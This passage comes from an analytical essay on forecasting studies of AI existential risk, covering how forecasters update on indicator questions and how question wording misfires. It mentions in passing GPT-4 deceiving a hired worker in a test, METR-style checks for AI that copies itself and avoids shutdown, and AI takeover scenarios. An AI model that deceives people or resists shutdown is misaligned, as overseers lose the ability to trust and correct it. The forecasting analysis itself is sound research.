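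In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, c is explosive economic growth caused by AI by 2030.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 1% | 40% |
| Explosive growth by 2030 | 1% | 44% |
| Extinction if growth explodes | 90% | 90% |
| Extinction if it doesn't | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Alice and Bob are 39 points apart in probability and 4.19 apart in log odds, which multiply to a disagreement of 1.63 in natural logs. They will agree exactly if growth explodes and keep a disagreement of 0.012 if it doesn't. Their compromise probability of explosive growth is 8.2%, so they should expect a disagreement of about 0.011 after learning the answer, 99.3% less than now. The drop is this large because they disagree mainly about whether explosive growth is coming, and not much about what it would mean for humanity.

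By 2030 Alice and Bob's dispute would be almost over, so an observer would hardly need to choose between them, but could still have little evidence about which of them has better judgment. On the compromise probability, the more likely outcome is that growth doesn't explode. Alice gave that outcome 99% and Bob gave it 56%, so it would favor her by only 1.8 to 1, which is a weak reason to trust her on the next subject.

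Suppose two forecasters both give an indicator even odds. If it happens, one will put catastrophe at 40% and the other at 2%. If it doesn't, both will put it at zero. Learning the answer is worth 33% of the maximum to the first and 12% to the second, but the likelihood ratio is 1, so the answer can't be evidence for one forecaster over the other. The value of discrimination is slightly negative, at −0.05, because a yes would increase their disagreement by more than a no would reduce it.

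When two forecasters have consistent probabilities and agree about the chance of c, the value of discrimination is always zero or negative, as in this example. A positive value therefore shows that they disagree about c, but not by how much, and a value of zero or below doesn't rule out a very large disagreement. Despite its name, the value of discrimination is about whether opinions will converge. To find out whether an answer will distinguish the forecasters, one has to compare their probabilities for c directly.

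### An observer who trusts both equally

Consider an observer who begins by giving even odds that either forecaster's set of probabilities is the right one to use. Before any answer arrives, the observer's forecast of catastrophe is the simple average of theirs. When the answer arrives, both forecasters move to their conditional forecasts, and the observer's trust shifts toward whoever gave the answer a higher probability. If forecasters A and B gave c the probabilities a and b, then after a yes the observer's forecast is

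[a × A's P(U|c) + b × B's P(U|c)] / (a + b).

If the question resolves no, the same formula applies, with 1 − a and 1 − b as the weights and the forecasts for a no in place of those for a yes.

The question about dangerous capabilities, which Rosenberg and colleagues put to concerned and skeptical forecasters in 2023, is a good test. It resolves yes if, by the end of 2030, METR (an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, then called ARC Evals) or a similar project concludes that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table uses each group's median answers.

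| | Concerned | Skeptical | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 25% | 1% | 13% |
| Catastrophe, before the answer | 23.3% | 0.11% | 11.7% |
| Catastrophe, after a yes | 25% | 1% | 24.1% |
| Catastrophe, after a no | 22.78% | 0.10% | 9.9% |

A yes favors the concerned forecaster by 25 to 1, so the observer's trust in that forecaster rises from 50% to 96%, and the forecast becomes

(0.25 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.01) / 0.26 = 24.1%.

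A no favors the skeptic, but only by 0.99/0.75, or 1.32 to 1. The observer's trust in the skeptic rises to 57%, and the forecast becomes

(0.75 × 0.2278 + 0.99 × 0.001) / 1.74 = 9.9%.

On these figures, the answer is worth 2.5% of the maximum to the observer, 1.6% to the skeptic and only 0.05% to the concerned forecaster. Almost all of the rise in the observer's forecast after a yes comes from the shift in trust. If the observer kept trusting both forecasters equally, a yes would raise the forecast only to 13%, the average of 25% and 1%.

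These numbers are group medians, used only for illustration, and no single participant necessarily gave all of them. The other medians imply the forecasts in the second row, whereas the groups' actual starting medians were 25% and 0.1%. Medians can also hide changes of mind. The median concerned participant's score on this question was 1.35% of the maximum, far above 0.05%. Some members of that group thought a yes would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would be reassured that the tests had caught it, and these reactions partly cancel in the medians.

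A pair of actual participants gives a less dramatic result. A concerned participant, whom the study calls Yael, put catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of a yes at 31.5%. A skeptic, called Blake, put them at 0.2% and 15%. After a yes, Yael would go to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%. After a no, they would go to 19.4% and 0.196%. An observer who trusted them equally would start at 11.6% and move to 20.7% on a yes or 8.8% on a no. A yes would favor Yael by 2.1 to 1, but it would widen the gap between their forecasts from 23 to 30 percentage points. A no would narrow the gap and favor Blake by 1.24 to 1.

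### Trust from a question both sides call irrelevant

Another question in the 2023 study was whether, by 2030, the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment. The median concerned participant gave this an 80% chance and the median skeptic 10%. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 21% with or without the requirement, and the skeptics' was 0.10% either way. The value of information was zero for the median member of each group, and the median value of discrimination was almost exactly zero.

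The observer's formula gives a very different result for the testing question. A yes would favor the concerned forecaster by 8 to 1 and raise the observer's forecast from 10.6% to 18.7%. A no would favor the skeptic by 4.5 to 1 and lower it to 3.9%. For the observer, the answer is worth 8.8% of the maximum, about three and a half times as much as the answer about dangerous capabilities. Value of information can also measure how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about which forecaster's probabilities to use. On that measure, the testing question scores 40% of the maximum and the dangerous-capabilities question 11%.

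The arithmetic gives the strange result that a law both sides consider irrelevant to catastrophe is the better evidence about it, because the observer assumes that either the concerned forecaster or the skeptic is right about everything. But one person could be right about American regulation and wrong about AI catastrophe, which makes four possible combinations. If the two subjects are unconnected, a yes still favors the concerned forecaster's view of regulation by 8 to 1, but the observer remains evenly divided between the two views of catastrophe, and the forecast stays at 10.6%.

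Suppose the observer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that each forecaster's views on testing and catastrophe are either both right or both wrong, and otherwise treats them as unconnected. A yes then raises the observer's forecast of catastrophe to about 12.2%, and a no lowers it to about 9.2%. These shifts are a fifth as large as they would be if the observer were certain of the connection. So the 8 to 1 ratio should count against the skeptic's view of catastrophe only to the extent that the skeptic's mistake about testing and low forecast of catastrophe have a common source.

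The assumption that the world usually changes slowly could be such a source. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics tended to start from it. If it led a skeptic to expect neither new testing rules nor an AI catastrophe, quick regulation would be some evidence against both forecasts. But if the skeptic's 10% came from a belief that Congress rarely passes anything, we would learn nothing about AI from the mistake. Similarly, a concerned forecaster who predicted the rules correctly may just know more about politics in Washington.

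*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes how we can learn more about some forecasters than others from one resolved question. Its imaginary forecaster Arjun uses a single idea, the competence of institutions, to answer questions about several crises. Bernice judges separately how well a government would handle each one. If Arjun is wrong about one crisis, his answers about the others become doubtful too, but the same mistake by Bernice casts much less doubt on her other answers. The two could give identical probabilities, so an observer would have to ask how they arrived at them.

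The skeptics said that testing rules would not change their forecasts, which is evidence against a common source. Someone who based both forecasts on the world changing slowly, but was unsure that it does, should worry more if regulation came quickly. But this evidence is weak. A skeptic might be so sure of slow change that one surprising law would look like a fluke. An answer of no change can also hide two effects that cancel out. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that regulation might reduce the risk, while its passage might be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to regulate. Participants had also been told to spend only about ten minutes on each such question.

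The case for a common source is stronger on the dangerous-capabilities question, because the skeptics' own numbers support it. The median skeptic would raise the forecast of catastrophe tenfold after a yes, which implies that doubts about such capabilities are part of the reason the current forecast is so low. The raised forecast would still be only 1%, so an observer who moves to 24.1% after a yes is also rejecting the skeptic's 1%, which the answer doesn't test.

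Whether an observer should reject a skeptic's 1% forecast depends on the reasons behind it. Several skeptics argued that killing every human being would be extremely hard, even for an AI that had killed a great many. A finding that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown does little to weaken that argument, so an observer who hears it from a skeptic should stay fairly close to 13%. Other skeptics doubted that AI would ever come to act against people's wishes. If the 1% depends mostly on that doubt, the finding undermines it, and the observer should end up much nearer to 24%.

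## Trying the questions on people who disagree

The concerned and skeptical forecasts in these examples come from an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 because specialists and superforecasters had not changed each other's views much in the XPT (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The two groups had spent four months of that tournament discussing risks to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments.

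Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. The new study covered a single subject, with fewer participants who each spent more hours on it.

### Eight weeks of argument

Each side had eleven members. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had given good reasons for their forecasts. The concerned members were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and Rosenberg and colleagues expected their forecasts to be above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended or approved the concerned members, several of whom had good public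 records on short-range questions. Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately left out people with middling forecasts, so the results describe only the two ends of the range of informed opinion.

The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the human population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

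Participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for indicator questions. The skeptics had extra reading on AI risk and three question-and-answer sessions with specialists, including one from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

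Participants and researchers proposed about 250 question ideas. Every two weeks the researchers picked about eleven, wrote them up quickly and asked for "flash" forecasts, which took about ten minutes each. They then wrote fuller criteria for the most promising ideas and asked everyone to spend about an hour on each. This produced 33 flash questions and four in-depth ones, with some overlap. All resolve by 2030 except one about explosive economic growth by 2070.

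### How far the forecasts moved

The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. The skeptics' average forecast, however, fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

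Little of this movement came from the other side's arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried credited the reaction of politicians and the public after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 that March. One of them went from 60% to 30%. Another participant went from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI might take over without killing everyone, a change that brought them little closer to the skeptics' view.

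Asking forecasters how they expect to update can expose a mistake, as it did for one skeptic. This person first put the probability of AI catastrophe at one in a hundred million, but saw about a 50% chance that the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upward. Anyone who expects to raise their forecast on average should have raised it already, so the skeptic did, eventually to one in a million.

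Scholars who try adversarial collaboration on scientific disputes don't always report a clear change of mind either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had new studies to react to, whereas the 22 forecasters had each other's arguments and eight weeks of AI news. The questions the forecasters were writing wouldn't resolve for years.

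### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting gap. The groups might not have understood each other, might expect different things by 2030, or might expect different things after 2030. They might also disagree about something broader than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

To check for misunderstanding, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists matched fairly well. For the skeptical side, both cited how hard it is to kill everyone, how many things would have to go wrong, and how little of the argument for AI risk anyone has tested. For the concerned side, both cited fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and commercial pressure to be careless.

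In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against a misunderstanding, but in their conclusion they call it strong. Moderate seems right, because the researchers judged the match themselves and didn't ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. Three of the eleven people in the concerned group were dissatisfied with the skeptics, while one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. Still, after this study it would be hard to argue that the superforecasters' numbers are low because nobody had explained the danger to them.

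### What the 2030 questions would change

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, some answer due by 2030 should bring them much closer together. The best candidate was the question of whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities, such as AI copying itself. For Blake and Yael, the median pair on this question, the answer should close about 5% of the 23-percentage-point gap between them, or roughly one point.

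Most of that expected narrowing would come from the question resolving no, which is the more likely outcome. The concerned side would then be slightly less worried, because several years would have passed without the danger appearing. The skeptics would hardly change their view, so the two sides should end up closer but still disagree.

In one of its two wordings, this question was the best at bringing together 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. No other question was best for more than seven. But some pairs would grow further apart. After a yes, Kim, a skeptic, would also be more worried than Ume, a concerned participant. Kim would rise from 0.02% to 5%, reasoning that a single uncontrollable "AGI virus" could then be enough for disaster. Ume would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that nobody would dare run such a test in the open and that a system which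 revealed these abilities to its testers would probably be well behaved.

The table shows how informative some of the questions were to the median member of each group, as a percent of maximum.

| What a "yes" by 2030 means | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI catastrophe | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
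| Experts chosen by the concerned side agree that alignment is solved in principle | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous capabilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters give a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 0.00% | 0.00% |

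Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. Four were about US growth, the testing law, whether AI would write published review articles and best-selling apps by itself, and whether Democrats and Republicans would split over the importance of AI. The other two were about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would all gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal.

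A question can have a value of zero even when its subject is relevant. More than half of each group did think that US growth had little to do with the risk, and some noted that 4% growth would not be very surprising, since the country had grown that fast in the late 1990s. But both groups considered instrumental convergence important. They rejected the question about it, which asked for four peer-reviewed examples in different domains. Ume thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another participant, Wesley, complained that everything depended on who judged them. The METR question covers much of the same subject and was among the best in the study.

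### Waiting for one's own side to change its mind

Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from the one about its own peers. The median concerned participant's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe would fall to 6% if the alignment researchers halved their own estimates, and rise to about 32% if they didn't. The median skeptic's estimate would stay at 0.10% either way. It would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5%, and fall to 0.02% otherwise.

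Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating a change of mind as a sign of news than saying they would simply follow their friends. If people whose reasoning you trust have become worried by 2030, something has probably happened that would worry you too, even if nobody thought in 2023 to write a question about it. This doesn't work between the two camps, because you can easily imagine people whose reasoning you distrust changing their minds for bad reasons. Gus, a skeptic, doubted that a change of heart among alignment researchers should matter much to someone who already found their arguments unconvincing.

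Such questions are useful for learning whom people trust, but they are poor evidence of whose forecast of catastrophe is right. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters from the XPT, so they were partly predicting their own opinion when they predicted that group's. Someone who knew the group well could answer correctly while knowing little about AI. An outsider also couldn't tell from a yes what had changed people's minds, and would still have to find and judge the underlying evidence.

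The question about superforecasters is a little more useful than that, because the groups disagreed about the answer. The median concerned participant gave a 30% chance that superforecasters would reach 5%, and the median skeptic gave 5%. A yes would therefore favor the concerned forecaster by 6 to 1, and it would mean that people who began as skeptics had seen something that alarmed them. The concerned group's 30% is also inconsistent with the superforecasters' own numbers, so the group was in effect predicting that the superforecasters would discover they had been wrong. Someone at 0.38%, the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction, can't consistently expect more than a 7.6% chance of ever reaching 5%.

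### After powerful AI arrives

Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (the median forecast was 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group), but they disagreed about what would happen after that.

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045. The median skeptic said 2450, and three skeptics said it would never happen. The skeptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of jobs that still needed people, as with self-driving cars. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance. Several concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up its own development and could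 act on the physical world through computers and people, without waiting for robots.

The groups also disagreed about what goals AI would have. Skeptics tended to argue that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which require killing everyone, and that violence and deception are inefficient ways to get things done. Concerned participants thought almost any ambitious goal would give an AI a reason to take the resources people depend on, or to remove people as a threat. They gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.02%.

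A survey at the end of the project covered a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When the first bad outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

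Rosenberg and colleagues infer from the last row that the groups put similar total probabilities on bad outcomes, 40% and 30%, and differ mainly about timing. (The skeptics' medians add up to about 110%, so adding their first three rows would give 40% too.) Some of this agreement comes from putting very different events in one category. In the skeptics' answers for the years before 2100, the three kinds of extinction add up to about 0.06%, and nearly all the rest is misery or mass death that humanity survives. In the concerned group's answers, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the total.

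The two groups also disagree when the question includes catastrophes that some people survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the median skeptic gave 1%.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute's online summary, that the focus on extinction might be misleading. Greenblatt thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction. The study's definition of catastrophe excludes a world in which AI holds all the power and keeps people alive. The participant who went from 65% to 55% had moved probability to such a world, and the study counts this as a reduction in risk.

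The question about explosive growth shows how much people can disagree about what an event would mean. The question was whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The concerned group's forecasts ranged from 15% to 75%, and the skeptical group's from 0.1% to 11.2%. Across both groups, ten people would become more worried after a yes, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change their forecasts of catastrophe. Vincent, a concerned participant, would move to 60%, reasoning that AI that can transform the economy can probably also destroy the world. Stella, in the same group, would move to 1%, reasoning that the criteria exclude output from AI that people don't control, so such growth would show that people had kept control.

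This was the concerned group's most informative question, at 8.93% of the maximum. Going by the median forecasts, a yes answer would favor their forecast of growth over the skeptics' by about 21 to 1. It would also make six of the eleven less afraid of catastrophe.

### Different ideas of good evidence

Much of the argument was about how to reason when there is no close precedent. Skeptics tended to list the steps needed for extinction, give each a probability and multiply, which produces a small number. Teshi, in the concerned group, called this "default-success" reasoning and the opposite "default-failure". In default-failure reasoning, people list everything that must go right for humanity to survive, and the same multiplication makes survival look unlikely. Both methods build in their answer by treating one outcome as the default.

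Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out this century, and the concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to see a dangerous system first.

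These observations are plausible, but the study didn't test them. Rosenberg and colleagues drew them from what participants wrote, and none of the questions measured how much someone trusts theory. The groups also differed in profession, social circle and perhaps personality, as the skeptics answered emails more readily and were better at meeting deadlines. With only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, nobody can tell whether their habits of reasoning produced their forecasts or whether something else produced both.

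### Why single answers moved people so little

Rosenberg and colleagues offer several reasons why the 2030 questions explained so little of the gap. One is that the years to 2030 are only about a tenth of the period up to 2100, and many skeptics placed the danger long after that. A safe 2030 would fit their view, but it would fit a concerned view with slightly later dates almost as well.

Another explanation is that the skeptics' starting probabilities were so low that they could not expect them to rise much without contradicting themselves. This explains why their expected changes were small, but not why the concerned group, which started at 25% and had plenty of room to move, also expected to learn little from any one question. The percent-of-maximum measure already adjusts for low starting points, and the medians on most questions were small for both groups.

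The researchers may also have missed better questions. They suggest that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to resolve much of the disagreement, because otherwise those people would already disagree less. That seems too strong, since a single question would resolve almost all of the disagreement between the imaginary Alice and Bob. The study shows only that its 22 participants didn't find such a question in eight weeks.

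Individuals did find questions that mattered to them. Rosenberg and colleagues looked at each person's most informative question and found a median value of 5.29% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.53% for the skeptics. These figures will be exaggerated, because each is based on the highest of up to 37 rough estimates per person. The best questions also differed from person to person, and about twenty different questions were the best at bringing some pair closer to agreement. A search for one question that divides two camps may fail because there are more than two views.

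Participants may also have pictured different events for the same question. If the question supposed that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person might imagine it holding out against a government, while a skeptic might imagine a laboratory trick that barely meets the criteria. One reason James, a skeptic, gave for discounting a yes on the METR question was that the capabilities might exist "but only barely". If participants did picture different events, the skeptics' answers understate how much the more alarming event would change their forecasts, and part of the measured disagreement is about wording.

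It is also unclear how well people know what would change their minds. One question was whether there would be two AI disasters of increasing size. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant's probability of catastrophe would move to 37% if the answer were yes. With an hour to think, the median was 17%, lower than the group's initial forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

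News during the study came closest to testing these predictions. The concerned group had expected US policy to make little difference to its forecasts. Its median would be 20% if the government adopted at least four of twelve measures that Luke Muehlhauser had proposed, and about 23% if it didn't. Yet during those eight weeks, three members cut their forecasts because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously, even though the government had passed none of the measures. They may have been responding to a change in attitudes that no question about laws captured, but a list of their stated updates would not have predicted the cuts.

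The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody gave forecasts for combinations of answers. The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. Two questions that each close 5% of a disagreement might together close anywhere from 5% to 10%, depending on how much they overlap, or more if each matters mainly when the other also happens. METR is more likely to find an AI that can copy itself in a world where AI also writes and releases better AI unprompted, so the answers surely overlap, but Rosenberg and colleagues don't know by how much.

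The conditional-tree study later covered combinations of answers, but only with superforecasters. Because the concerned group did not do the same exercise, the finding that most of the disagreement lies beyond 2030 applies only to single answers. Several surprising answers together might settle much more of the disagreement.

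## Writing questions that resolve as intended

A judge has to resolve each question using only its written criteria, so a question can resolve yes when nothing worrying has happened, or no when the worry behind it has come true. The score then measures something other than what the forecasters disagree about. By December 2026, there had been enough news about AI to show which questions from 2022 and 2023 have these faults.

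### A yes that means little

One expert in the conditional-tree study would have been more worried if a deployed AI system did something deceptive and an investigation found that it wasn't a mistake. McCaslin and colleagues turned this into a question that resolves yes if any one of three conditions is met by 2030. Two involve an incident that leads to an inquiry or does at least $10,000 of damage. The third requires only that a leading AI company publicly report deceptive behavior by one of its most advanced systems, even in a test.

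OpenAI had arguably met the third condition before the main survey began in July 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published that March, describes a test in which GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight so that a hired worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Yet the superforecasters gave the question a 32% chance of resolving yes, and the experts 66%. Both groups were presumably forecasting whether the expert's worry would come true and paying little attention to the third condition. A question whose conditions are joined by "or" is only as hard to satisfy as its easiest condition. Another question in the study, about AI and nuclear weapons, would resolve yes if just one serving official of a nuclear power said that the country planned to add AI to its launch protocol.

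Both studies also included a question about whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system "after" it had shown power-seeking behavior, such as hacking, manipulating people or getting around the developers' restrictions. The writers must have meant "because of" rather than "after". Companies routinely retire old models, so a company could satisfy the criteria by switching off an obsolete model that had once tried to manipulate somebody in a test.

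The question about US testing rules is loose in a different way. It resolves yes if the government requires testing of "AI systems" before deployment, but it doesn't specify which systems. The Food and Drug Administration was already reviewing AI software for medical diagnosis before 2023, so a judge who read the question literally could have resolved it yes on the first day.

### A no that misses the warning

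Another expert thought it would be a warning sign if AI systems began helping to develop AI systems. The resulting question is due in 2026, and at least two of its three conditions must hold:

- Journals in the top half by impact factor have published three review articles written solely by AI.
- Three apps written solely by AI are in commercial use.
- More than 70% of the most-cited mechanical engineers say in a survey that they couldn't do their current research without AI.

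None of these measures whether AI is developing AI. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The question could still resolve no even though the expert's warning sign has appeared.

The adversarial collaboration's own question on this subject requires an AI to write better AI-writing software "without being asked" and to deploy it without permission. People at OpenAI ask for this work, so it doesn't count, however fast it progresses.

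The question about war between major powers resolves yes only if there is an official declaration. Russia never declared war on Ukraine and called its invasion a "special military operation". If the United States and China fought for a year without declaring war, the question would resolve no. The median concerned participant would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 40% if the question resolved yes, presumably because of the fighting rather than the declaration.

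Numerical thresholds can also exclude serious events. The question about escalating AI disasters requires one event with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and another within three years with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. Two disasters that killed 9,000 and 90,000 people but did little economic damage would not meet these thresholds, although two expensive software failures that killed nobody could. Rosenberg and colleagues had to clarify the question twice while people were forecasting it, first to exclude AI drones in Ukraine, because similar violence could have happened without AI, and later to exclude falls in a company's market value.

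### Judges and benchmarks

When public facts can't settle a question, a panel usually decides how it resolves. This works well if the panel has to establish what happened, but some panels would have to make the judgment that is in dispute. The tree study's question about AI killing more than a million people can resolve yes only if a panel concludes that the world's response has reduced the chance of a repeat within three years by less than 10%. That conclusion is a forecast about a rare catastrophe, which nobody can check by observation, and panelists who disagree about AI risk will probably disagree about it too.

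Other questions depend on one person's opinion. One resolves yes if the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is at least 90% confident that a certain kind of planning, strategically aware AI exists. Another can resolve yes if Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of AI models, thinks progress in his field has been at or above the 80th percentile of what he expected. A forecaster can do well on these by knowing Carlsmith or Olah.

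The voting rule and the choice of panelists also matter. The collaboration's ultimate question resolves yes only if more than 80% of a panel from the study's funder believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. Two doubters on a panel of ten could therefore prevent a yes. Half of the panelists would work on long-run risks and half on global health and well-being. Rosenberg and colleagues did better with one of their regulation questions, where any panel would include equal numbers of people recommended by each camp.

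Several questions rely on surveys that nobody has promised to run. One depends on Gallup conducting and releasing a poll on January 1, 2030, and another depends on Pew Research doing the same, but neither has a rule for what happens if there is no poll. The Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040 handles this better because it resolves as ambiguous if nobody holds the required test.

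Benchmarks go out of date, and the question about aligned AGI relies on two existing tests but runs until 2070. One is a set of exams in 57 subjects, on which the question requires an average of 90%. The largest GPT-3 model had scored 43.9%, so 90% probably looked like a high bar at the time. But once a test's questions have circulated online, models may be trained on them, and a high score then means less. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned a leading programming test that February. Models had already seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Flawed checks could keep a system below a question's threshold even if it has the ability the test is meant to measure.

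A criterion can lose its meaning even if it doesn't involve a test. One condition in the collaboration's question on cyberattacks is that at least half of the ten most expensive attacks before 2030 rely on AI. That sounded alarming in 2023, but once most programmers use AI every day, attackers can be expected to use it too.

### Forecasts that depend on an "if"

Each of the four indicators that McCaslin and colleagues posted on Metaculus has a *conditional pair*, one forecast of extinction if the indicator happens and another if it doesn't. When an indicator resolves yes or no, the forecast whose condition failed becomes void and can never be scored, while the other stays open until 2100. If an indicator resolves as ambiguous, neither forecast can be scored.

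This gives forecasters little reason to think hard about unlikely conditions. The superforecasters gave the question about a million deaths an average chance of 6%, so by their own estimate, a forecast conditional on a yes has a 94% chance of being void. Under a proper scoring rule, they would still have an incentive to forecast honestly, but it would be only 6% as strong as without the condition. Unfortunately, the conditions that skeptics find least likely are often the ones that would change their minds most.

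People can also interpret "given c" in two ways. A forecaster might consider only what c would cause, or might also consider what c would reveal about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues judged from participants' written reasons that most did the second. They therefore warn against concluding from a forecast that a participant thinks an event is good or bad in itself.

AI regulation shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI becomes alarming by 2030. Strict rules have an 80% chance of passing if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Without the rules, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if AI becomes alarming and 2% if it doesn't, and the rules would cut either risk by a quarter.

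If the rules pass, the two cases are equally likely, because 0.2 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.2. The forecast of catastrophe is the average of 15% and 1.5%, or about 8.3%. If the rules don't pass, the alarming case is only about 6% likely, and the forecast is 3.1%. This forecaster believes that regulation reduces the risk by a quarter, yet correctly gives a forecast more than two and a half times as high with regulation as without it.

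The same problem arises when forecasters expect less risk if a policy passes. The median concerned participant put the probability of catastrophe at 18% if the US government adopted at least five of Luke Muehlhauser's twelve policy proposals, and at about 28% if it didn't. Some of that gap may reflect faith in the policies, and some the belief that a government able to pass them would handle other dangers well too. Estimating the effect of the policies alone requires a different question, such as what the risk would be if a lottery decided whether they passed.

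The second reading is the right one for comparing forecasters, because an observer in 2030 will learn everything the event reveals. But the writer has to specify that reading in the question.

### The questions in December 2026

Most of these questions stay open until 2030, so an early count would be misleading. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve yes as soon as it happens, but can resolve no only at the deadline. The first answers will therefore be mostly yeses, which favor whoever gave the higher probability. In the collaboration, the concerned group's median was higher on 30 of the 37 questions, and the skeptics' was higher on four.

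Of those four questions, the one with the clearest yes so far was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the mathematician David Hilbert's open problems, or one of the open Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of it in November 2026, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

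Alpöge guided much of the approach, but this shouldn't prevent the question from resolving yes. The criteria require only that someone found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI. A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy makes the final decision.

The median skeptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so a yes favors the skeptics by 2 to 1. That might surprise anyone who expected rapid progress in AI to vindicate the concerned side. These were quick forecasts from two small groups, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Neither group thought the answer had much to do with catastrophe, and the median concerned participant would be slightly less worried after a yes.

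The table covers this question and nine others. A ratio after "yes" or "no" is the likelihood ratio that the answer would give.

| What a "yes" means | Concerned | Skeptics | Evidence by December 2026 | Criteria met? | Whom the answer favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of the listed mathematical problems by 2030 | 10% | 20% | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, subject to the panel | Skeptics, 2 to 1 |
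| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030 | 65% | 70% | Vast machine-checked proofs, but uneven results on ordinary software | Open | Hardly matters: 1.2 to 1 at most |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030* | 17% | 33% | Very fast growth at one large company | Open | Yes: skeptics, 1.9 to 1. No: concerned, 1.2 to 1 |
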